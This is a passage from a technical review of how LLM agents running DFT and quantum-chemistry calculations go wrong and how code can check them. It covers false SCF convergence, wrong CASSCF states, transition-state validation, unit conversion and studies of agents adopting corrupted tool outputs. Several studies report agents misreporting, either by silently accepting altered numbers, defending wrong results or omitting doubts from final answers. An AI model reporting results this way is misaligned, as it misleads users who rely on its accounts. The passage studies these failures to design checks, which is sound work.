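A tighter tolerance may help little, as happened with uranium dioxide. The ordinary loop reported convergence at the same state for tolerances from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁷ eV. The probe lowered the energy by as much as 1.46 eV and widened the band gap, the energy that separates filled from empty electron states, from 0.56 to 3.08 eV. Its first step changed the energy by only 5 × 10⁻⁷ eV, but the drop grew about a millionfold within 11 steps.

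The cobalt monoxide calculation failed partly by chance. Its energy was still oscillating, with successive changes of +3.4, −0.70 and +0.42 meV, when a change of +0.06 meV fell below the tolerance of 0.1 meV and ended the run. The program returned a metallic state, but the probe found an insulating state 0.79 eV lower in energy.

To measure how often this happens, Sotoudeh took every experimentally observed magnetic oxide of seven transition metals in the Materials Project that was stable or nearly so and had at most 20 atoms in its cell, apart from 22 compounds that had served for an earlier test. Of these 366 entries, 23 contain tungsten and behaved strangely with one of its pseudopotentials, so the main count leaves them out. Four of the other 343 did not report convergence. Among the 339 that did, 57 failed the probe, or 16.8%. (With tungsten included, the rate is 17.4% or 20.0%, depending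 on the pseudopotential.)

Many of the errors were large enough to change a conclusion. The reported energy was more than 100 meV too high in 23 entries, and more than 500 meV too high in nine of them. For comparison, the entire site preference on platinum is about 100 meV. Ten materials changed from metal to insulator. The worst case was GdCrTeO₆, whose reported energy was 5.8 eV above that of the state the probe reached. Its magnetic moment changed from 3.25 to 8.00 Bohr magnetons and its band gap from 0.06 to 2.71 eV, so an agent that accurately copied the original output would have described an insulator as almost a metal.

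A checker could not have found these runs by looking at how their energies settled. Among the last six energy changes, the sign flipped at least twice in 37% of the failures, but also in 34% of the passes. The residual, the remaining mismatch between the loop's input and output, was hardly more useful: its median was 0.024 in the failures and 0.020 in the passes. There is a mathematical reason why a small residual can mislead. If θ is the potential that goes into the loop and r is the difference between the potential that comes out and θ, then

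∂A/∂θ = χr

where χ describes how the electrons respond to a change in the potential. When r is zero, the slope of the free energy is zero too. That holds at the bottom of a valley, but it also holds on a ridge.

Restarting with the original algorithm doesn't replace the probe. When Sotoudeh repeated the failed runs and restarted them with unchanged settings, the restart revealed the failure in only 15 of 56. Most of the others returned to almost the same energy.

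Agreement between different algorithms is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sotoudeh put an old programming error back into VESPAW, the DFT code developed for this work, so that its Hamiltonian (the operator from which a code computes the orbitals and their energies) no longer matched its formula for the total energy. Five algorithms then agreed on a state of magnesium oxide that lay 7.5 meV too high. The descent probe passed as well, because it used the same faulty Hamiltonian. A separate test, based on Janak's theorem, caught the error by checking whether

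Δₙ = ∂E/∂fₙ − εₙ = 0

Here fₙ is the number of electrons in orbital n, and εₙ is the energy the code prints for that orbital. The test freezes the orbitals, changes fₙ by about a hundredth of an electron, and compares the slope of the total energy with εₙ. A mismatch above 5 meV counts as a failure. The faulty code was off by 92 and 190 meV for the two orbitals tested. Sotoudeh recommends this test for new functionals and new versions of a code.

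The 16.8% comes from Sotoudeh's modified protocol and is not an error rate for the Materials Project. The protocol started every run from scratch, used a different kind of smearing and lined up all the magnetic moments in the same direction. Aligned moments are a poor starting point for some materials. Of 42 entries that the database lists as antiferromagnetic, meaning that their moments cancel, seven failed from the aligned start, while four of 41 failed from the database's own arrangement. The rate also varies with chemistry, from 5 or 6% for compounds of manganese or nickel to 63% for those of cobalt. We can infer little from the 16.8% about a non-magnetic surface such as platinum with CO.

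Passing the check also doesn't prove that the program found the right state. When the probe on cobalt monoxide started from a run with another smearing method, it passed but stopped at a nearly metallic state 0.60 eV above the insulating state it had found before. Somebody still has to try several magnetic arrangements and compare their energies.

Even so, the probe is worth running for magnetic oxides, especially where the calculation treats f electrons as outer electrons. Of the 26 compounds of that kind in the census, 13 failed. The probe took a median of 0.84 times as long as the run it tested. If a warning is enough, the probe can stop as soon as the drop exceeds 10δ, which took a median of seven iterations in the failed cases. Agents are unlikely to run such a test unprompted. DREAMS has one agent for runs that fail and a debugging tool for finished results that look wrong, but a false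 state with a plausible energy may not trigger either.

### Convergence to the wrong electronic state

Sometimes the user wants a state other than the lowest, usually an excited state, which determines what light a molecule absorbs. Many excited states mix several arrangements of the electrons and call for a multireference method, which treats those arrangements together. In one widely used method, the complete active space self-consistent field (CASSCF), the user selects a small set of electrons and orbitals, called the active space. The program includes every way of distributing those electrons among those orbitals and optimises the orbitals at the same time. During the optimisation, another orbital can replace one that the user wanted in the active space. The calculation then converges with the right number of orbitals but describes the wrong state.

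Lee and Rondinelli (2026), in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, gave an agent running on Claude Opus 5 a written procedure for such problems, which they call a decision ladder. It has eight rules in order of priority:

- **A to C:** the job crashed, or one of the self-consistency loops did not converge.
- **D:** the calculation converged to an incorrect electronic state.
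- **E:** the active space or the number of states is too small.
- **F:** the result disagrees strongly with published work on similar molecules.
- **G:** the target is a Rydberg state, in which an electron occupies a very diffuse orbital.
- **H:** the calculation has converged with the intended orbitals and sensible occupations, and it agrees with what the literature leads one to expect.

Under Rule D, the agent checks how many electrons each active orbital holds on average and which atoms and atomic orbitals contribute to it. If an intended orbital has left the active space, the agent returns to a set of converged orbitals, replaces the unwanted orbital with the missing one and restarts with settings that make another swap less likely. It has to identify the orbitals again each time because their numbering can change between runs. The agent also compares the CASSCF energy with the energy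 from the simpler Hartree-Fock method. A CASSCF energy well above the Hartree-Fock value indicates a faulty active space or a failed optimisation.

The ladder is only advice. The agent may overrule it, as long as the agent states what it is overruling and why, bases the decision on something a reader can check in the same output, and records the departure.

The test covered 84 molecules with 558 published excitation energies. With the ladder, the number of energies from the agent that Lee and Rondinelli could match to the right state rose from 139 (24.9%) to 246 (44.1%). The number of matches rose most for Rydberg states, from 6 to 57 out of 124. For states with two excited electrons it rose from 0 to 14 out of 30, and for transition-metal compounds only from 9 to 10 out of 48.

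It is doubtful that the ladder made the energies more accurate. The mean error fell from 0.373 to 0.339 eV, but the two averages cover different sets of states. On the 109 states that both versions identified, the error was 0.268 eV with the ladder and 0.242 eV without it. The version with the ladder also ran 576 calculations, compared with 131 for the version without it, so some of the extra coverage may come from more attempts. When the agent received the published active spaces and the other details of the reference calculations, its mean error dropped to 0.023 eV on the 378 energies it reproduced. The agent seems to have much more trouble choosing and identifying the state than operating the program.

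Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues examined the same kind of decision in the records of El Agente Quntur, which used GPT-5.6 models to calculate 32 excitation energies. For cytosine, one of the bases in DNA, the agent was asked to optimise the orbitals jointly for two states. That calculation converged, and the energy correction that follows it also finished. The agent then inspected the orbitals and rejected the energy because the lone pairs on oxygen and nitrogen, electrons that take no part in bonding, were no longer in the active space.

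Three repair attempts failed to produce a converged two-state solution with the lone pairs in place. The agent then took the orbitals from an earlier four-state calculation, which had kept the lone pairs, and used them without further optimisation. It reported 4.661 eV, against a published value of 4.68 eV, and labelled the number as a fallback. The label matters because the close agreement does not show what the requested two-state calculation would have given.

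An energy close to the reference can also belong to a different state. For furan, the agent reported 6.344 eV, which is 0.024 eV from the reference, but it had calculated a Rydberg state. The reference describes an excitation within the molecule's ordinary bonding orbitals and their antibonding partners. For naphthalene, the agent reinterpreted the symmetry labels in the literature and replaced its first state with another whose energy was closer to the reference, but neither was the reference state.

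Four of the 32 reported states differ from the reference states, but the average error includes them as ordinary results. That average is 0.239 eV, about half the 0.459 eV of the best of six automatic procedures for choosing the active space, although the model and that procedure each had the smaller error in 16 cases. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues therefore describe the average as a measure of numerical agreement, not of validated accuracy. For a single answer, the checker should require the state's energy, its character and the orbitals that support that character.

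### Matching a saddle point to its reaction

In the study of chemical reactions, a saddle point is often the intended result. The transition state is the highest point on the easiest route over a reaction's energy barrier, where the energy falls in one direction and rises in all others. A frequency calculation should give exactly one imaginary frequency at a transition state and none at a stable molecule. This count doesn't show whether the transition state belongs to the intended reaction, because the transition state of a different reaction also has one imaginary frequency.

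Yang, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Cloudra*, describe an agent system that checks the rest with ordinary code. The code first confirms that the frequency calculation used the optimised structure, with no atom displaced by as much as three millionths of an ångström. It then needs an intrinsic reaction coordinate calculation, which follows the path of steepest descent from the saddle point in both directions. The last structure on each side goes through a free relaxation and another frequency calculation. Both must end at a minimum, and their bonds and spatial arrangement must match the reactant and product that the agent declared. (If a side breaks up into separate molecules, each one has to pass as a minimum.)

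One task shows what goes wrong without this link. The agent had to find the barrier for closing a ring, starting from an intermediate with separated charges. Both the full system and a version without the enforced checks calculated an energy difference of about 18.84 kcal/mol (one kcal/mol is about 0.043 eV). The version without the checks reported this as the requested barrier. The full system's agent identified the saddle point as part of a direct route from reactant to product and left the requested barrier unresolved.

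In another task, on a molecule that flips between two mirror-image forms, both versions reported a barrier of 23.48 kcal/mol, close to the reference of 23.01. Only the full system had verified which structures the saddle point connects, so a user of the other version would have had no evidence for its answer.

Yang and colleagues ran four versions of the system once on each of 50 tasks, with the same language model. The full system averaged 0.805 out of 1. The simplest version, which had neither the enforced checks nor the tools for recording a mechanism, averaged 0.584, and a version that had the tools but left the checks optional averaged 0.704. This supports making such checks compulsory, but the developers designed the benchmark and gave 30% of the score to the supporting evidence that the full system requires. That part of the score accounts for slightly more than half of the full system's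 gain over the simplest version. On 26 barriers that all versions calculated, the mean error was 1.17 kcal/mol for the full system and 1.54 for the simplest, while the median error was the same.

For ten of the tasks, the correct answer was that the permitted methods could not reach the requested target. In ten of the 40 runs on these tasks, the agent earned full marks for its supporting calculations and none for its conclusion. The structures and paths it reported passed their checks but did not answer the question.

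## Reading the right number in the right units

A converged output file contains hundreds of numbers, and many of them are energies. The agent has to pick out the one that answers the question and pass it on with its meaning intact. A bare "0.1078" could be an adsorption energy, a difference between two adsorption energies or a band gap, in any of several units. The checker should therefore send back any extracted number that arrives without these details:

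| Detail | In the platinum case |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Total energy with CO on top minus total energy with CO in the fcc hollow |
| Unit, as the program printed it | Rydberg |
| Normalisation | Per CO molecule, with one molecule in the cell |
| Sign convention | A positive value means that the hollow has the lower energy |
| Reference state | CO in the hollow, on the same slab with the same settings |
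| Source | The last converged total energy in each of the two relaxation outputs, with file name and line number |

Finding the right quantity can be hard because a program may print several values for it. Quantum ESPRESSO prints a total energy after most rounds of the self-consistency loop and marks only the converged one with an exclamation mark, so a script that takes the first match for "total energy" returns an unconverged value. VASP prints several versions of the energy, which differ in how they treat the smearing. Any of them may work, but the agent has to use the same one for both sites.

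*El Agente Gráfico* (2026) grades these details separately in its rubric for calculating the ring strain of cyclopropane, the energy that the molecule stores because its three-carbon ring bends the bonds. The rubric awards 10% each for, among other things, converting the energies from hartrees, extracting the enthalpies and Gibbs free energies correctly, using the right reference energy, and getting the right magnitude and the right sign. The reference is cyclohexane, a nearly strain-free ring of six carbon atoms, so the agent also has to halve its energy before comparing it with cyclopropane's.

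If nobody records the unit, the model has to guess it. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions about stored DFT results, in this case the energies needed to break a molecule's bonds. When asked which bond had the highest dissociation free energy, the agent picked the right kind of energy from three and correctly inferred that the unit was kcal/mol. When asked for the lowest bond enthalpy, it found the right value but labelled it kJ/mol and didn't name the bond. One kcal is 4.184 kJ, so a reader would think the bond was about a quarter as strong as the calculation had found.

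### A factor of two that looks plausible

The table gives conversions between the energy units an agent is likely to encounter. The last two units are per mole of particles, and the others are per particle.

| | Ry | hartree | eV | kJ/mol | kcal/mol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rydberg (Ry) | 1 | 0.5 | 13.6057 | 1312.75 | 313.755 |
| 1 hartree | 2 | 1 | 27.2114 | 2625.50 | 627.509 |
| 1 eV | 0.0734986 | 0.0367493 | 1 | 96.4853 | 23.0605 |
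| 1 kJ/mol | 0.000761760 | 0.000380880 | 0.0103643 | 1 | 0.239006 |
| 1 kcal/mol | 0.00318720 | 0.00159360 | 0.0433641 | 4.184 | 1 |
| Platinum case | 0.00792 | 0.00396 | 0.1078 | 10.40 | 2.486 |

With the round figures used earlier, Quantum ESPRESSO would print a total of −1469.97290 Ry for CO in the hollow and −1469.96498 Ry for CO on top. The difference is 0.00792 Ry, or 0.1078 eV. If that difference is misread as hartrees, it becomes 0.2156 eV, which is also within the published range of 0.10 to 0.24 eV, so checking against that range would not catch the error.

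Most other unit mistakes would give values outside that range. An agent that forgot to convert would report 0.00792 eV, and one that converted twice would report 1.467 eV. The factor-of-two error can stay within the range because the top is 2.4 times the bottom, so any correct value between 0.10 and 0.12 eV can double without leaving it.

How well the range works as a check therefore depends on where the correct value lies. Xia, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *VASP Agent*, ran the same platinum problem with another agent and another DFT program. They found the hollow favoured by 0.165 eV and took the agreement with the published range as support for their workflow. The range rules out a factor-of-two error in their value, since doubling it gives 0.33 eV, which is too high, and halving it gives 0.083 eV, which is too low. For the DREAMS value, only the unit in the output file can show whether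 there is such an error.

Quantum ESPRESSO prints "Ry" on the same line as the total energy. The code that extracts the number should also read the unit from that line, and stop if the unit is missing. The unit shouldn't come from the model's memory, because the model may give the unit that another program uses.

The code should also subtract before it rounds or converts. If an agent rounds the two totals to −1469.97 and −1469.96 Ry in its notes, the difference becomes 0.01 Ry, or 0.136 eV, which is 26% too high and again inside the published range. Converting each total separately is also risky. If one script uses 13.6 eV per rydberg and another uses 13.6057, that mismatch alone puts an error of more than 8 eV into the difference. Subtracting first and then converting with 13.6 changes the answer by only 0.04%.

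### Converting once

An agent can easily convert units twice because some software converts them automatically. The Atomic Simulation Environment, a Python library that DREAMS uses to prepare its input files, can also read Quantum ESPRESSO output, and it returns energies in electronvolts. The agent may then convert them again because Quantum ESPRESSO itself works in rydbergs.

Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, measured how large such errors can become. Their system reads physics papers for a public collection of experimental limits on dark matter. Each limit is a curve showing how strongly a particle of a given mass could still interact with ordinary matter. Papers plot this strength, called the coupling, in different ways, but the collection needs one standard form.

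One paper plotted the square of the coupling to the electron, so somebody had to take a square root. In an early version of the system, both the language model and the conversion code could do this. Sometimes both did, and sometimes each left it to the other. The results were wrong by about eight orders of magnitude, although the model had read the curve correctly. (If a coupling is 10⁻⁸, its square is 10⁻¹⁶, so leaving out the root is enough to cause an error of that size.)

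Two rules removed these errors. The first requires the model to return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity, and only a reviewed set of conversions in code may change them. With this rule, the extracted curve for the same paper came within about 10% of the reference. The second covers cases in which the model converts the values anyway but still labels them as squared. Before converting, the code checks whether the values are plausible for the stated quantity, and it skips the square root if they are already in the range for an unsquared coupling. In one case, this kept a curve within about 15% of the reference, when a second root would have put it off by six orders of magnitude.

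The size check works because couplings and their squares differ so much in size. It can't distinguish rydbergs from hartrees, which are too close in size. Automatic repairs based on size can also introduce errors, since a correct squared value may look as if it is missing a power of ten. Yuan and Ramanathan therefore switch off the automatic correction of unit prefixes when it is unclear which quantity is plotted, and send the paper to a person.

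The same study also gives evidence against banning the model from converting values. Besides this fixed pipeline, Yuan and Ramanathan tested an agent that wrote its own code, did its own conversions and could check its results against the paper. An extraction succeeded if it covered the right range of masses and at least 90% of the compared points lay within a factor of two of the reference. With Claude Fable 5 as the model, the agent succeeded in 52.6% of cases and the pipeline in 20.9%. For one paper, the agent used the printed equation to convert a decay rate into a coupling, while the pipeline quoted the equation but left the values unconverted.

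The comparison covers two whole workflows that also differ in how they read figures, so it can't isolate the effect of the conversion rule. It does suggest that flexible conversion helps when each paper defines its quantities differently. A DFT program prints its energies in the same unit every time, so there is little to interpret, and a short table of constants in code is safer. In either design, the record has to show what converted the number and what it was converted from.

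When a model does convert a value from a text, code can redo the arithmetic. Sharma's pipeline tests whether each extracted number follows from the quoted passage after known conversions, such as from rydbergs to electronvolts, and 95.3% of 169 numbers passed this test.

### What dimensional analysis catches

Dimensional analysis treats every quantity as a number with dimensions, such as mass or length, and checks that both sides of an equation have the same dimensions. The check takes little effort and needs no reference value, but a case study in *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) shows that it has clear limits.

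A researcher who was new to the subject built a simulation of graphene growing in a hot tube furnace, using GPT and Claude models to write the input for a program called MOOSE. Chiang and He sorted the failures into eight categories: geometry, missing physics, misuse of MOOSE's components, wrong forms of equations, units and parameters, numerical instability, faulty links between parts of the simulation, and wrong results that the assistant defended. One researcher classified all the failures during the work, so the study does not show how often they occur.

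Two of the errors concerned the density of the gas. The density ρ follows from the pressure P, the molar mass M, the gas constant R and the temperature T:

ρ = PM / (RT)

One version of the code multiplied by 1/M where it needed M. Dimensional analysis catches this error because the result no longer has the dimensions of mass per volume. The other error was entering carbon's molar mass as 12 instead of 0.012 when the program expected kilograms per mole, which made the related part of the reaction calculation wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Dimensional analysis does not catch this one, since 12 kg/mol is still a mass per mole. Storing the value with its unit, as "12 g/mol", and having the code convert it would have exposed the mistake.

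Together, these two errors almost stopped the reaction in one version of the model. The assistant explained the lack of methane consumption as normal for such a slow reaction, so asking it whether the result made sense would not have revealed the errors.

The inlet velocity had the right unit but the wrong value. One input file had gas entering the tube at 14.6 metres per second when the correct speed was 3.45. The test at that stage missed the error because it checked only the shape of the flow, which doesn't depend on the inlet speed. The error was found thirteen prompts later, after it had passed through several stages of the model.

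Calculating the speed from the inputs takes a few lines. The flow rate was 100.5 standard cubic centimetres per minute, where "standard" refers to the volume the gas would fill at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. At the inlet, at 300 K and about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, the same gas fills about 1,040 times that volume. Dividing the volume flow rate at the inlet by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives 3.45 metres per second. The same calculation at the furnace temperature of 1273 K gives 14.6 metres per second, which may be where the wrong value came from.

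Dimensional analysis can catch some unit errors, but only if the variables carry units. In *Text2Model*, Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had language models write chemical reactor models in Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems. Across 26 reactors, GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced, made 50 unit conversion errors. In another 63 cases it mixed incompatible units, such as joules and calories in one equation. The simulation software can check units, but GPT-4o had declared most quantities as plain numbers, without units for it to check.

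Rupprecht and colleagues had trained a much smaller model on such reactors, and it used Modelica's built-in types for quantities such as concentration and density. It mixed no units but still made 41 conversion errors. A wrong value with a correct unit label passes the software's check, as the molar mass of 12 would.

Ordinary code can cover most of what dimensional analysis misses, but each kind of error needs its own check:

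| Error | Does dimensional analysis catch it? | What code can check instead |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted factor in a formula | Yes, if the factor has dimensions | – |
| Rydbergs read as hartrees | No, both are energies | The unit on the same line as the number |
| Energy per cell reported as energy per atom or molecule | Not if the code treats counts as plain numbers | The number of atoms or molecules in the structure file |
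| Reversed sign | No | Which of the stored totals is lower |
| Enthalpy in place of free energy | No | The label beside the number |
| Value for the wrong temperature or pressure | No | A separate calculation from the inputs |
| Swapped crystal axes | No | Axes matched by length or direction |

A mistake in normalisation can produce the same wrong number as a mistake in units. Suppose the agent doubles the platinum cell so that it holds two CO molecules, moves both from the hollow to the top site and forgets to divide by two. The energy difference is then 0.2156 eV, the same value that the confusion with hartrees would give. Counting the carbon atoms in the structure file reveals the cause. "Per mole" can also be ambiguous. For silicon disulfide, SiS₂, the energy per mole of atoms is a third of the energy per mole of formula units, and both are written in kJ/mol.

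The sign of ΔE needs a separate check because ΔE can physically be positive or negative. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Xia and colleagues measure every structure's energy relative to the most stable one, so none of their differences is negative. Their 0.165 eV for the top site means the same under both conventions. But if the top site had been the most stable, their table would have listed a positive number for the hollow site, and a script that checked only the sign would have picked the wrong site. The safest test ignores the reported sign, finds which site has the lower stored total energy, and compares it with the site named in the answer.

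A range check is sometimes enough to catch a wrong value. In the furnace model, a tool for measuring flow used an inconsistent sign convention and gave negative values for methane at the inlet. A negative amount of gas is impossible, so code can reject the value without identifying the cause of the sign error.

Two different quantities can also share a name and a unit. Sharma gives the example of a "40 Ry" cutoff in two DFT programs, which can apply to the plane waves in Quantum ESPRESSO and to the real-space grid in SIESTA. The number therefore has to come with the program's name. Sharma's small model named the right program in only eight of ten expert-labelled cases.

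### Comparing like with like

A correctly extracted number can still look wrong if the checker compares it with the wrong reference. A flat sheet of atoms has two lattice constants, a and b, and publications differ on which side of the cell they label a. When Sharma compared a with a and b with b, some recomputed cells seemed to differ from the published ones by several per cent. Sorting each cell's constants by length before comparing them brought the same results into agreement to within one per cent.

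Suppose a paper reports a = 5.70 and b = 5.90 Å, and the new calculation returns a = 5.92 and b = 5.72 Å. Comparing by label gives errors of 3.9% and 3.1%, while matching the shorter sides and the longer sides gives about 0.3% for each. Sorting by length works when only the lengths matter. If the answer concerns a property along one axis, such as stiffness, the agent has to match the directions in the crystal and keep the property with its axis.

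Some papers report only one of the two constants. Comparing it with whichever recomputed value is closer would always select the smaller error and could make the agreement look better than it is, so Sharma leaves such cases out of the main comparison. Yuan and Ramanathan do choose the closest curve when the repository has several suitable ones for a paper, but they warn that a close match doesn't establish that the two curves describe the same physical situation.

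A comparison also can't reveal an error that affects both sides equally. Yuan and Ramanathan convert the extracted curve and the reference to the same form before comparing them. If that conversion multiplies both by the same wrong factor, the ratio between them stays the same. Likewise, in the platinum case, a script that reads both the agent's and an expert's output as hartrees will give matching results, but both will be twice the true difference. The conversion code needs its own test on an input whose correct result is known.

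Automatic answer checkers, which compare a model's answer with a reference answer, must recognize when answers in different units are equal. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) gave such a checker a Python interpreter and a unit-conversion tool to calculate whether two differently written answers were equal. On a set of difficult cases, its verdicts were right 91.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the model it was built from. Extra training accounts for part of that gain. On cases where the checker called a tool, its accuracy rose from 76.9% before the last stage of training to 90.0% after it.

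Such a checker needs a reference answer. A user with a new question doesn't have one, and the reference may itself contain a unit error. The conversion tool also relies on the units in the text it receives, so it would correctly accept 0.00792 hartree as equal to 0.2156 eV, even though the output file gave the number in rydbergs.

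## When the tool's result and the model's expectation disagree

A result can pass the checks on set-up, convergence and units but still contradict the model's expectation. The agent may then accept a wrong result because a program produced it, or reject a right one because the number looks odd. Telling the agent to trust the tool makes the first mistake more likely, and telling it to be sceptical makes the second more likely.

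### The odds when two sources disagree

Suppose a tool returns the right answer with probability t, the model working alone gets it with probability m, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds that the tool is right and the model wrong, against the reverse, are

t(1 − m) / [m(1 − t)]

The table applies this to three cases, and assumes that two wrong answers never happen to match.

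| Tool right | Model right | Odds, tool to model | Tool right, given a disagreement | Model right | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 17 to 1 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 80% | 85% | 1 to 1.4 | 38% | 53% | 9% |
| 80% | 10% | 36 to 1 | 78% | 2% | 20% |

The odds always favour whichever source is more reliable on that kind of question. In the third row, the model is so rarely right that its disagreement is hardly evidence against the tool. The chance that the tool is right falls only from 80% to 78%. The tool is still wrong about one time in five, even though the odds favour it over the model by 36 to 1.

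For a simulation, t has to be the chance that the agent's whole calculation gives the result a correct one would have given. This covers more than the program's arithmetic, which is almost always right. About one in six of the magnetic-oxide runs in Sotoudeh's census failed the descent probe, so t for such materials is at most about 83%, even before counting errors in the set-up.

The assumption that errors in the tool's result and the model's expectation are independent is also doubtful. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, list the model's own mistakes among the causes of these conflicts. The model may choose the wrong tool, pass it wrong arguments or misread its output. In a DFT study, the same model often writes the input and forms the expectation. If it overlooks a request for LDA, it may set up a PBE calculation and also expect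 a PBE value, so the result would match the expectation even though the calculation used the wrong functional.

Shared errors of this kind mostly show up as false agreement. Suppose they raise the second row's chance that both sources are wrong from 3% to 8%, while each source stays as reliable as before. The chance that exactly one is right then falls from 29% to 19%, so fewer disagreements prompt a check even though both sources are wrong more often.

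### How often agents accept a wrong result

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured what agents do when a tool returns a wrong result. They gave 14 models three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a code executor, which runs a program the agent writes and returns the printed output. For each tool, they took a correct output and changed only the part that mattered to the answer.

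The code executor is the closest of the three to a simulation program. The agents used it on 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. After each successful run, the test software replaced every printed number o with

o′ = s × o × r  or  o′ = s × o / r,  where r = 1 + p/100

The sign s is +1 or −1, so half of the altered results also had the wrong sign. For the smaller errors, p was between 1 and 100, so r was between 1.01 and 2. For the larger errors, p went up to 10,000. In the platinum case, p = 40 would change 0.1078 eV to 0.1509 or 0.0770 eV, or to the negative of either.

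Yang and colleagues report two measures. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer contains the altered content, out of those in which the tool returned it. The override rate is the same share, counted only on items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. (Despite its name, the override rate counts wrong tool results that displace right answers, not the reverse.) The averages for the smaller numerical errors, and for comparably plausible errors in the other two tools, were:

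| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

With the larger numerical errors, the code-executor rates were still 24.5% and 22.7%. These rates apply only when a tool has failed, so how often users get wrong answers also depends on how often the tool fails. At an adoption rate of 35.5%, about one answer in 280 would contain a wrong value if the tool failed 1% of the time, and about one in 14 if it failed 20% of the time.

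Being able to solve a problem did little to keep a model from adopting a wrong result. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems on its own but adopted 60.4% of the smaller errors. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with nearly the same score on its own, adopted 4.9%. Adoption also varied with the type of error and the operation. Agents adopted 56.3% of the altered results that kept the right sign, but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They adopted 13.0% of the altered results for addition and 57.1% for logarithms, perhaps because a sum is easier to check roughly.

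When the user, rather than the tool, gave six of the models the same altered number, the adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, and the override rate from 39.4% to 0.2%. Greater trust in tools than in people may not be the only reason for the drop, because the two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool at all, and the prompt for the tool condition told it to use the tool. Whether the tool or the user supplied the information made little difference with web search and document summaries, where the models had less chance of working out the answer themselves.

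The agents often noticed that something was wrong. Two of the models, both versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, expose their full reasoning. In the code-executor runs where they adopted a smaller error, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases and contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. Yet the smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 runs, and the larger one in 12 of 173. Across all the models, 4.2% of the final answers that adopted altered search results or numbers included a warning about the tool. Without Muse Glimmer, which warned far more often than the others, the figure was 1.5%. A checker should read the reasoning where it is available, because the final answer may omit doubts recorded there.

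Yang and colleagues also tested four more capable models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, but only with web search. On 90 questions, they adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the altered answers, with override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. Each question was run only once, so these rates are very uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%. The rates also can't be carried over to numerical tools, because a search result can be newer than the model's training data, which makes deferring to it more reasonable than deferring to a wrong logarithm.

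### Earlier and related tests

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models a broken calculator and 300 problems to solve, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The calculator's answer had a wrong digit, order of magnitude or sign. Accuracy was as much as 47% lower than the same models achieved without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong output and invent a justification for it.

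A short warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model also reasoned step by step. GPT-4 started at 86% and gained only three points.

Sun and colleagues also asked the models to accept or reject an output. The models did better at this, and the larger ones rejected most wrong outputs even on problems they could not solve. Whether they noticed an error depended more on how many characters had changed than on its numerical size. This is a problem for DFT energies, where a late digit can matter. If one character of the platinum total changed, from −1469.96498 Ry to −1469.96398 Ry, ΔE would shift by 0.0136 eV, about 13% of the answer.

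An agent can't calculate a DFT energy without a tool, so a closer comparison is with another tool whose answers are hard to predict. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a graph neural network trained to predict a research paper's subject from its text and citations. The agent with the largest model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, gave the same answer as the tool in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases. The tool was right only 30% to 71% of the time, depending on the group of papers.

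The tool could also return a score that flags predictions likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases the agent made one call, read the predicted subject and never asked for the score. The prompt had told the agent to consult the tools, so the study measures how it used the output, not whether it chose to call. Small models deferred less than larger ones, with agreement rising from about 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at seven billion. Yang and colleagues, whose models were mostly newer and larger, found that the bigger ones generally adopted fewer errors. It is therefore unclear whether over-reliance grows or shrinks with capability.

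### Rejecting a right result

A model that ignored its tools would score perfectly on a test where every tool output was wrong. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how often models accept wrong results and how often they reject right ones, using the same 542 factual questions for both. Each model first answered without a tool and then received a tool result known to be right or wrong.

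Four small instruction-following models kept their correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases when the tool was wrong. When the models were wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When both were wrong, the best response was to report the conflict and give no answer, but the models repeated the tool's value about 80% of the time. Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong tool results and found none that acknowledged the disagreement.

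Models seem to reject correct results even less often in arithmetic. The six models that Yang and colleagues tested with a correct code executor averaged 99.8% accuracy. The risk is probably greater in science, where a model may have been trained on a lot of text about a question without learning what a particular method predicts.

### What prompts and training change

Yang and colleagues tried three extra instructions on six models. The first was for the agent to compare the result with what it knew or could derive. The second was to carry out one substantially different check if it saw a conflict, instead of repeating the original code. The third was to report any conflict to the user.

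| Instruction | Smaller errors adopted, code executor | Accuracy with a correct executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Disclose | 38.6% | 99.9% |

The instruction to verify was the best compromise across the three tools, since comparing lowered accuracy when the search results and summaries were correct. But on average about three-quarters of the errors still got through with the instruction to verify, and its effect varied widely by model. GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Gemma 4 31B's stayed at about 20%.

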